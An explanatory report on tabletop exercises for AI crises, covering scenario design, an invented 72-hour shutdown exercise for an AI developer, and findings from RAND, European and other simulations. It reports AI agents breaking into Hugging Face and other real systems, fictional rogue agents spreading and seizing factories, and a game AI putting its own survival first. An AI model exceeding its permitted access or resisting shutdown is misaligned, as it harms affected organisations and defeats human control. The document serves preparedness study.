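A company can find out in an afternoon whether its night staff know how to take a model offline, if the exercise requires somebody to do it. Planners may be drawn to whatever disaster is already on everyone's mind, which for the executives in Curi's article is a large cyberattack. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that G7 finance ministers approved tabletop drills on frontier AI in October 2026, with scenarios much like the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. Any one organisation has good reason to start with a cyberattack, but if they all do, nobody practises for other kinds of disaster.

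### Choosing a scenario

In the mid-2000s, the US government wrote 15 national planning scenarios and used them to decide which capabilities emergency services needed. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Planning for the most likely disaster doesn't guarantee good preparation either. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

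Mengesha and colleagues want governments to prepare for a varied set of scenarios without first ranking them by likelihood. They start from four classes of threat: loss of control, the concentration of power, AI-assisted biological harm and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, they ask three questions with two possible answers each. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI takes the critical step by itself or waits for a person to approve it. This gives eight combinations of answers per class, and each combination gets one scenario. If several scenarios fit a combination, they choose the most severe.

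Raters then compare every scenario with a list of 65 actions a government might need to take, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each pairing, they judge whether the action is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how much the action would help and how much damage it would do.

So far the team has tried this on only 13 of the 65 capabilities. It supplied the ratings itself, at most two per capability, and describes the results as illustrative. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking just one could make the whole response fail. The team also estimated the gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise, at 62% for loss of control but only 36% for cyberattacks. If that holds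 up, cyberattacks, the disaster executives most expect, are among those that existing institutions are best placed to handle.

A company could borrow this grid, but it couldn't rehearse all of it. Four classes of eight scenarios make 32, which would take eight years at one exercise a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues put the size of their library at 28 in one place and 29 in another, but even 28 would take seven years. By the end, the company would have long since retired the models that the earliest exercises were about.

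So the company has to choose which scenarios to rehearse. In the pilot, scenarios within a class differed from one another about as much as the classes did, so it may be more useful to keep the class and change one of the answers than to take one scenario from each class. For an AI developer, the most important answer is whether access to the model is concentrated or widespread, because that determines whether the company can switch the model off.

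### Finding the injects

Planners still have to turn the scenario into injects, and it is easy to write only the ones they already know how to answer. Engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries search for hazards more systematically, using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes the method for AI companies, whose safety frameworks did not describe any such structured method in detail.

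The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid. They then draw a diagram of the commands that pass between managers, engineers, software and other parts of the system, and the information that comes back. For each command, they ask what would happen if it never came, was given wrongly, came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, lasted too long or ended too soon. Finally, they work out what could cause each error.

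A command to take a model offline could go wrong in four ways. Nobody might give it, because the night staff think only the chief executive is allowed to. An executive might give it when the model is not to blame. It might come before a hospital has moved to a backup, or stay in force for days after the danger has passed. Planners can use each failure as an inject, though only the first is obvious. Mylius suggests that companies could share the results of such an analysis with governments for use in tabletop exercises.

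The method takes time, though perhaps less than its reputation suggests. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been fixed. The analysis depends on a complete diagram, however. If the analysts leave out the company that rents the servers, they will not consider what happens when it cannot be reached.

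### An invented 72 hours

The following exercise is invented. The players work for an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers and sells access to other businesses. They are the deputy chief executive, the night security lead, the engineer who runs the service, the head of customer operations, a lawyer and a press officer. The chief executive is on a long flight. Facilitators play the banks, the power operator, the hospitals and the government, and two evaluators keep time.

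Before the session, the planners write down what has really happened in the scenario so that the players' answers can be scored. Someone has opened several hundred accounts with the developer and is using them to attack banks and a power company with AI agents. The players do not know this, and for much of the weekend they cannot tell whether an attacker is misusing the agents or the developer has lost control of them.

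The exercise starts at 5 p.m. on a Friday, which is payday. Payments are failing at three banks, and a security officer at one of them calls the developer's night desk to ask whether anyone there has noticed anything odd. The players must decide whether to declare an incident and who will lead the response.

The players will be tempted to wait for proof, which can take a long time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an internal alert went off on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. On that timetable, the players would still have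 an unexplained alert when the 72 hours ended. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. A developer that gets such a call should therefore consider early on that its own model may be involved.

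At 9 p.m., four hours in, a regional power operator reports that its control room is getting false readings and that part of a city has lost electricity. The banks' investigators send a list of accounts they have traced to agents running on the developer's model. But some belong to ordinary people who gave an agent their bank password so it could manage their money. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that banks were already dealing with such agents in October 2026, including some that appeared to act without a prompt from the user. The players must decide how far to restrict the model and who may order the restriction.

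The players can do more than leave the model running or shut it down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, lists several milder steps. A company could slow the model down, limit who can use it, disable one of its abilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. In *AI already too powerful*, Lieu argues for the bill, which he introduced, by saying that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," and this is an equally good argument for the exercise. In this example, the players might block the accounts on the list and stop all agents from logging in to banks, while leaving the rest of the service running.

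Two hours later, a hospital in the blacked-out district starts moving patients because its generator is failing. The participants now have to decide whom to notify. A danger to life can shorten the legal deadline for telling the authorities, and the developer also needs to notify the banks, the power operator and its server provider. The company can send these notices before it has established the cause, stating what it has seen, what it has switched off and what it does not yet know, though the lawyer may want to wait.

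The fourth inject comes at 2 a.m. on Saturday. Blocking the attacker's accounts has not stopped the attack, because the attacker is using others. A government official calls to say that the model is a threat to national security, that the company has 90 minutes to take it down, and that a letter will follow. Twenty minutes later, a group of hospitals warns that its laboratories use the model to decide which test results doctors should see first. The security firm repairing one of the banks' systems is also using it. The players have to work out whether anyone present has the authority to switch off the model based on a phone call, and who would be hurt if they did.

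The call has a precedent. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw two new models, Fable and Mythos, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. A formal letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., three hours after the deadline. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models late that evening.

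The order covered only foreign nationals, including people inside the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that the company saw no option but to cut off every user. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. The planners can turn this into an inject by asking whether the engineer can keep the model running only for the hospitals if the official agrees to spare them.

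The proposed Act would change the legal position by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The company would have to warn its users as far as practicable and preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, so an appeal would be unlikely to help within the 72 hours.

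By 7 p.m. on Saturday, people are queuing at cash machines. A journalist has obtained the banks' list of accounts and asks the press officer whether the company's AI has attacked the power grid. A denial may prove false within hours, but the evidence so far firmly links the agents only to the banks, so a full admission would go too far. The wording also matters to the banks, whose own plans include reassuring customers, Mills reports. One economist has raised the possibility of a bank run in which agents move their users' savings to accounts that pay more interest. The players should at least let the banks see the statement before releasing it.

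The last inject comes at 5 a.m. on Monday, hour 60. Payments are working again, and the attacker's agents have been silent since the model went down. The hospitals want the model back before the working day starts, but the government has not withdrawn its order. The players must decide who can approve restarting the model and what evidence that person should ask for. Most emergency shutdown plans need this step, but it is easy to forget.

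### Keeping score

The players can finish this in four hours if the facilitator skips the time between injects. Five of the injects get 20 minutes each, and the official's deadline runs for its full 90 minutes. That makes 190 minutes of play and leaves 50 for the discussion afterwards. The evaluators measure real minutes from when the facilitator reads out an inject. The targets below are invented, and a company would set its own before the session.

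| Decision | What the evaluators record | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Minutes until someone with the authority does so and names a leader | 10 |
| Restrict the model | Minutes until an order, and whether the players considered milder steps | 15, and yes |
| Notify others | Notices drafted to the right recipients, out of eight on the planners' list | 8, with no guesses stated as fact |
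| Switch off the model | Minutes until a decision, and how many dependent hospitals get a warning first | 90, and all of them |
| Speak in public | Claims in the statement that the evidence did not yet support | 0 |
| Restore the model | Whether the players name an approver and the evidence required | Both |

Time to decision is the easiest of these to measure, but it is also the easiest to misuse. A deputy chief executive who shut everything down in the first five minutes would record an excellent time even though the shutdown cut off every hospital. The table therefore pairs the two decisions about the model with a check on their quality.

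Adding the scores together would also mislead. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, a response could fail because it lacked just one of 12 capabilities, and much the same is true here. If the players write eight perfect notices but cannot find anyone with the authority to switch off the model, the company has failed the exercise.

The scores measure decisions and drafts, so a separate drill is still needed to time the shutdown itself. They are also of little use for comparing companies, because each company chooses how hard to make its scenario. They are more useful for comparing one company's results when it repeats the same exercise a year later, preferably with a different deputy on duty.

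### The same attack with a downloadable model

For the second run, the planners change one fact. The agents now run on an open-weight model, which the attacker has downloaded and installed on rented machines in several countries. The players work for the developer that released the model.

Three of the six decisions disappear, because the players have no service to restrict on Friday night, switch off on Saturday or restore on Monday. They can remove the model from the company's website, but other people's copies will keep working. They also no longer need to find out which hospitals a shutdown would harm, since a hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it. In the first run, those three decisions took up 130 of the 190 minutes, or about two-thirds of the executives' exercise.

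The official could still call with a deadline, but nobody at the company could meet it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill is written mainly for hosted models. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering a model through a hosted service or something similar. The government would revise these definitions every year and would have to consider how developers release their weights, so it might add companies that publish open-weight models, but those companies would still have no way to shut the models off.

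The players must still decide whether to declare an incident, whom to notify and what to say, but all three decisions become harder. They should probably first notify the companies renting out the machines, which can turn them off once they know which ones to look for. The press officer has to tell a frightened public that the developer cannot stop its own model. Someone may also point out that the company could have foreseen this when it released the weights.

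People outside the company do most of the remaining work. Banks can block agents from customers' accounts, which Mills says JPMorgan and others have begun to do. The power operator can send staff to check the equipment instead of trusting its screens. The developer can help by explaining how the model behaves, and a rival with a stronger model could offer it to the defenders.

The pilot ratings by Mengesha and colleagues suggest how much the defenders lose in this second run. When the team counted only actions that would change the course of a crisis at an acceptable cost, containing a deployed model qualified in 32% of scenarios, more than any other action. Mobilising institutions qualified in only 4%, although it ranked at or near the top under most of the other rules. These figures come from very few ratings, but they fit the example. Without a switch, the players are left mostly with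 coordination, which is nearly always useful but seldom enough to end the attack.

The second run is also realistic. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face advertised as having no safeguards, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and one person may download many models, so the figure is weak evidence of how many attackers there are. But because these models are available, a developer should also rehearse the version in which it doesn't control the model.

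### Two corrective actions

Suppose in the first run, the head of customer operations took 70 minutes to confirm that the hospitals used the model, because they had bought it through another software company. The first corrective action is to list the hospitals, utilities and security firms that depend on the model, including those that buy it indirectly. Each entry needs a fallback, such as an earlier version of the model, and a phone number that someone answers at night. The head of customer operations has 60 days to finish the list. Two weeks later, the night staff call 20 of the numbers at 2 a.m. and count how many are answered.

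Suppose also that in the second run, the players mostly argued over who was in charge once the developer could not stop the attack. The second corrective action is to write a playbook for an attack that uses a model nobody can switch off. The night security lead has 90 days to agree on it with two banks, a power operator and the main companies that rent out servers. Mengesha and colleagues advise governments to name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance. A company cannot make that appointment, but it can ask the government in writing who would lead, and record the answer or the lack of one.

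Playbooks of this kind are relatively cheap. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security, and incident response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, but the commercial interests they disclose mainly concern testing, audits and standards. Once the playbook exists, the company should repeat the second run with the banks and the power operator playing themselves.

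## What have published AI crisis exercises found?

AI companies have published almost nothing about what their own exercises revealed, so the available findings come from exercises run by research organisations. Players in these exercises usually act as government leaders. They repeatedly struggle to establish what has happened, depend on AI developers to explain it, and ask for plans that nobody has written. The designers wrote much of this into the scenarios, so findings that the scenarios did not predetermine are more useful.

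### RAND's "Day After AGI" series

RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, runs the largest series. Its "Day After AGI" exercises deal with crises during the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the team. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had together spent more than 1,400 hours playing. At two hours a session, that averages about 13 players per session.

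The players usually act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council who advise the US president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players need no preparation, and an expert briefs them on the crisis. The designers also supply possible courses of action, as if the players' staff had drafted them. The players work out what the crisis means and recommend a response. Then the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process.

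*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercise sessions that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take control of factories.

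The players' preferred response in the first turn depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its cooperation, the players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

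In the second turn, all four groups knew that the agents were responsible and wanted to attack them, but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to unplug vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it, but did not know what to unplug first, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, because private companies, some of them foreign, build and run the machines. Two groups discussed how the public would react, and could not agree on whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous robots.

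Smith and colleagues concluded that players had three priorities. Players wanted a way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, which may need help from AI companies because they have most of the expertise. They also wanted sturdier infrastructure with backups, and a plan, written before the crisis, for finding and shutting down compromised systems.

Players in another RAND scenario received the same briefing but disagreed about how to respond, largely because of the beliefs they brought with them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions. US intelligence first tells the players that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims to have already reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind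 China wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who worried most about safety would give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions on biological weapons with 119 people for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. In the scenario, an accidentally released virus, made with the help of AI, causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

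*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption from AI, the newest and largest batch RAND has published. Players had to consider what the country would need if economic stability, social legitimacy and technical control were all at risk of collapse. These games come closer than RAND's other scenarios to the public revolt that worries the executives in Curi's article.

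### The European exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members over two turns.

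In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the ministers lose their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

Shamir and colleagues list several issues that dominated the discussion. One was when cyberattacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis. The players spent time debating this when they could have been responding, and concluded that governments should agree on triggers in advance. For example, a government might decide that a crisis begins when an attack stops payments at several banks for a day. A fixed trigger could miss an unusual attack, but it would at least bring the right people together.

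A second issue was how to act against a national champion. The ministers had promoted FlowGPT's developer as a strategic asset, so moving against it meant admitting they had governed it badly and accepting the political and economic consequences. Yet the players also saw public funding and government purchasing as ways to make developers share more information. A government can attach conditions to its money before it pays, but in the middle of a crisis, the money it has already spent mostly gives it a reason to protect its investment.

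The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them, even though the developer had an interest in playing down the danger. The fourth issue was how to prevent misuse of the open-weight model.

The fifth was how to protect critical infrastructure. Some proposals would have restricted access to the AI model, and others would have simulated attacks on important systems to find weak points. National agencies had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, so the players could not decide what to protect first. RAND's American players found much the same gap when they asked what to disconnect.

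The two remaining issues went beyond the immediate emergency. Players considered whether to share intelligence about the threat with only a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly, because negotiating during the crisis was too slow. They also saw the crisis as a chance to get funding and political support for lasting improvements. They found specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk more useful than a general public warning or silence.

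### Loss-of-control simulations and race games

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held a simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington, which it describes in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Players represented bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers including China. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI developer might have lost control of a system. Later reports suggested foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI.

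The institute concluded that current methods of crisis response may not cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The institute did not report how many people took part or what they decided. It had also briefed the participants on its own research into AI risks just before the exercise, so it is hard to know how much of their concern came from the simulation.

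Intelligence Rising is a game about competition to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, most often with 8 to 12 players. Two teams play governments, and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams may keep their moves secret. A facilitator then works out the results of all the moves at once, using judgement and dice rolls.

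In these games, company teams often told governments that they cared about safety while giving it low priority internally. Governments reacted slowly. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and teams often discovered it only near the end, when their earlier successes no longer mattered much. Games usually ended better if rival states coordinated. Pausing development also often helped, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that such caution may be less realistic.

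The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, offers to run a tabletop exercise for outside groups. The exercise grew out of *AI 2027*, the project's scenario in which AI systems help to build better ones and surpass human ability by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a session with a dozen players. One played the US president, another represented everyone working on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

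A dice roll determined the AI's values. Adler's roll produced an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. The players' choices could still change the ending, but with a different roll they would have faced an AI with different values.

### Did AI company staff take part?

Intelligence Rising provides the clearest evidence of company participation. Four of its 43 games were for AI companies, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss their findings for all the games together, so readers can learn little about how company staff in particular behave. Girven's "industry leaders" may include people from AI companies, but they could equally come from other industries.

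Other recent events included both business people and officials. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes three days of discussions and tabletop simulations whose participants included policymakers, technologists, business leaders and national security experts. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used five RAND exercises, along with interviews and published research, to study how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks of advanced AI. They think governments alone are unlikely to manage those risks in time.

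The Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with CIGI, a think tank on international governance. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. One day of discussion cannot establish how likely those scenarios are, though the urgency may be justified.

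### Which findings came from the players?

Several findings recur, but designers can produce a finding by leaving the players no alternative. For example, players who aren't told who attacked them will ask who did it. A finding is more informative when the players could easily have responded differently to the same script.

| Recurring finding | Where it came up | What the designers supplied | What the players added |
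|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders cannot tell what has happened or whether claims about AI are true | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, the European exercises and the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation | An unidentified attacker, unproven claims or ambiguous intelligence | The best responses to different attackers rule one another out |
| Governments need information and expertise from developers | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises | Crises that turn on what a private company's model can do | Public funding and purchasing could make developers share more |
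| Plans and lists of vulnerable systems are missing | Robot Insurgency, the European exercises and the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation | A crisis larger than any that existing plans were likely to cover | Officials could not say what to protect first |
| Countries must cooperate, but find it hard | Robot Insurgency, the European exercises and Intelligence Rising | A threat that crosses borders, or rival national teams | A channel to China would be useful before a crisis |
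| Competition leads companies to neglect safety | Intelligence Rising | Competing teams and unusually fast progress in AI | Players expected companies to promise more than they did |

The last finding is the most likely to reflect the designers' choices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game around conditions that resemble a race, and deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. They later found that the faster pace was more accurate, but this doesn't support their picture of how companies behave. They acknowledge that the three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and so pushed its story in particular directions. Only 17 of the 43 games had a completed record form, so the researchers relied largely on memory for many of the others.

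Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but a game that starts with a race cannot show that one will happen. It can illustrate how a race might go wrong, for example through the late discovery of stolen secrets.

The demand for quick attribution has some support from a real incident, in which OpenAI did not realise at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. But in the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the players already knew the culprit and still had no good way to stop it, which suggests that attribution alone would not be enough.

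The evidence that governments lack a list of vulnerable systems is also fairly convincing, because officials in separate exercises on two continents ran into this problem, and neither script required it. However, a minister without staff in the room may not know about a list the ministry already has. Someone could settle this with a few phone calls after the session.

RAND's method also makes every session likely to end with a list of things to acquire. Its notetakers listen for issues, capabilities and playbooks, including ones that the discussion only implies, and its analysts later choose the important ones. The Robot Insurgency players could ask for secure communications, backups for finance and food, and a channel to China without having to pay for any of them or give one up to get another. The list is a reasonable starting point for planners, but a poor guide to dividing a government's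 limited budget.

The exercises overlap in authorship and method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among dozens of independent tests would be. Predd and Smith each helped write three of the RAND publications, and the European exercises used the same "Day After" method. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models, helped develop the European exercises, and one of the resulting priorities was more independent capacity to test models. The institute's involvement does not make that recommendation wrong, and the American players wanted something similar.

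Smith and colleagues may repeat Robot Insurgency with players who can identify the attacker quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. If the new groups made clearer or less dangerous decisions than the earlier ones, that would be evidence that the added capability helps. If they had trouble with the same decisions, governments could spend the money for that capability elsewhere. For a fair test, RAND would need similar players in both versions, because Two Moonshots showed that players' existing beliefs strongly influence the advice they give.

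### What stand-ins cannot show

Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 17 were current or former officials. Everyone in the fourth session had worked in government, but nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. RAND asked players for only "light roleplay", which meant representing the interests of a post without having to imitate anyone who had held it. This is a sensible way to collect ideas from varied people, but it does not predict what a particular defence secretary would do.

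Having only four groups makes prediction harder still. Even if all four had made the same choice, there would be a serious possibility that most groups would choose differently. If only 47% of such groups would normally make that choice, four in a row would still make it about one time in 20. This calculation also assumes that RAND picked its players at random, but RAND looked for people with an interest in AI policy and followed up recommendations from those it had invited.

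More experienced players would help, but they would still have little to lose. Nobody in the room faces an election or a lawsuit, or has family in the city without power. The session also ends after two hours, whereas a real crisis may last for days and leave leaders short of sleep. Real officials can act abruptly, as when they reportedly gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline in June 2026. Players who know they can talk until the session ends are under much less pressure to do that.

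The evidence about executives is weaker. In most Intelligence Rising games, the people playing company leaders came from universities, think tanks, student groups and similar organizations. When they promised safety in public and neglected it in private, they showed how they expect executives to behave, and although they may be right, the games cannot confirm it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and most players know far less about how AI companies work internally than about American politics.

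Nobody can play a superhuman AI accurately either. Adler points out that a real one would probably have made better plans than he did. Players who defeat an AI played by a person therefore have little reason to feel safe. Losing to one is somewhat more informative, since it may expose a weakness that even an ordinary opponent could use, provided the facilitator did not make the attack succeed too easily.

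## Do tabletop exercises improve the response to a real disaster?

Hospitals, police forces and disaster agencies have held exercises for decades, and a few soon faced the kind of event they had rehearsed. Studies have found plenty of evidence that people feel better prepared after an exercise, but very little that they respond better to a real disaster. Official inquiries into several disasters suggest that an exercise's value depends largely on whether anyone fixes the problems it exposes.

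### Feeling prepared and performing well

A 2017 review by Skryabina and others covered 86 studies of exercises for health workers. Participants generally knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent afterwards, and the exercises often exposed gaps in plans. Few of the studies measured what happened later, so the researchers could not tell whether the gains last or lead to a better response.

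The evidence has hardly improved since. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (2026), a review by Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, found 13 studies that reported measurable results from tabletops on the care of casualties before they reach hospital. The reviewers sorted the results using the Kirkpatrick model, a common scale for judging training, and added a category for performance during the exercise itself.

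| What the researchers measured | Studies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Reaction: whether participants found the exercise useful | 10 |
| Learning: whether they knew more or felt more able | 10 |
| Applied learning: how well they performed during the exercise | 8 |
| Behaviour: whether they later used what they had learned | 2 |
| Results: whether their organisation or its response improved | 3 |

Only one of the 13 studies followed people into a real disaster, the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, and most of them had taken part in a live exercise rather than a tabletop. The other study of behaviour recorded that doctors later took on jobs such as coordinating their department's preparations. Prashanth and colleagues also left out cybersecurity exercises unless they had a medical component, so their figures are weak evidence about the exercises that AI companies are most likely to copy.

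In many studies, participants only rate themselves before and after the exercise. In *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, care-home staff raised their median self-rated readiness from 4 to 5, and everyone who completed both questionnaires agreed that the exercise had helped. But 22 of the 52 participants did not complete both, and people who liked the exercise may have been more likely to do so. The study also did not measure whether the staff then contained an outbreak any faster.

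It can also be hard to tell what caused an improvement. *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation in coastal Karnataka* reports large gains among 78 people in India, but they had attended both lectures and a tabletop. The tabletop may well have contributed, since *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* describes a study in which lectures improved preparedness more when teachers combined them with tabletop exercises.

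A few researchers have measured what people do. *Training Nurses for Disasters* describes a comparison of 40 nursing students who prepared for a bioterrorist attack through either a simulation or ordinary workshops. The simulation group remembered more and had better practical skills. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two full-scale exercises at least four months apart. They carried out 69% of the expected actions in the first and 84% in the second, and cut the time to gather a crisis team from 23 minutes to five. After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its existing plan.

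The Swiss results are encouraging because assessors watched the staff instead of asking them how they felt. But the study covered only four pharmacies and had no comparison group, and staff may have improved partly because they had learned what an exercise was like. The exercises were also full-scale, so the results provide little evidence about tabletops.

Enthusiasm for exercises is stronger than this evidence justifies. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, which covers 29 papers, calls exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster response but also calls for more rigorous evaluation. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 studies with useful lessons on design, but only six gave enough information to meet more than half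 of the quality criteria. In several studies, the people who developed the exercise also drew the lessons from it.

### Two rehearsals for the Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people as a crowd was leaving the Manchester Arena. Health services and police had each rehearsed for a similar attack, but they used what they learned very differently.

The health services held two exercises in March 2017. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders, who worked with a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would receive. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff used the plan in real time to handle 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86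 health workers, nearly all of them in Manchester, who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017. Of the 86, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

The participants rated their own training at 3.61 on average, against 3.06 for the other group. But the two groups rated their performance on the night almost the same (4.06 against 3.94), and they gave similar answers about communication, equipment and whether they had understood their roles. Out of 18 such comparisons, only the one about personal training showed a clear difference. That difference is probably not due to chance, which alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand comparisons.

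The exercises may have done more good than this suggests. Several participants said that colleagues who had missed the exercises relied on those who had attended, which would improve everyone's performance and narrow the gap between the groups. In interviews, one consultant described learning to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and another interviewee said that fixing some minor problems beforehand had let the team concentrate on getting blood to patients. The casualty plan was still unfinished in May, and one responder said managers would not have used it without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Because managers used the plan, ambulance controllers did not have to ring each hospital to ask how many patients it could take.

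The interviews by Skryabina and colleagues are believable evidence that exercises improved the response, but they do not show how many patients benefited. All the evidence is self-reported by staff, and several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, a government agency that had helped to test the plan. The researchers therefore go too far when they call their findings "strong objective evidence".

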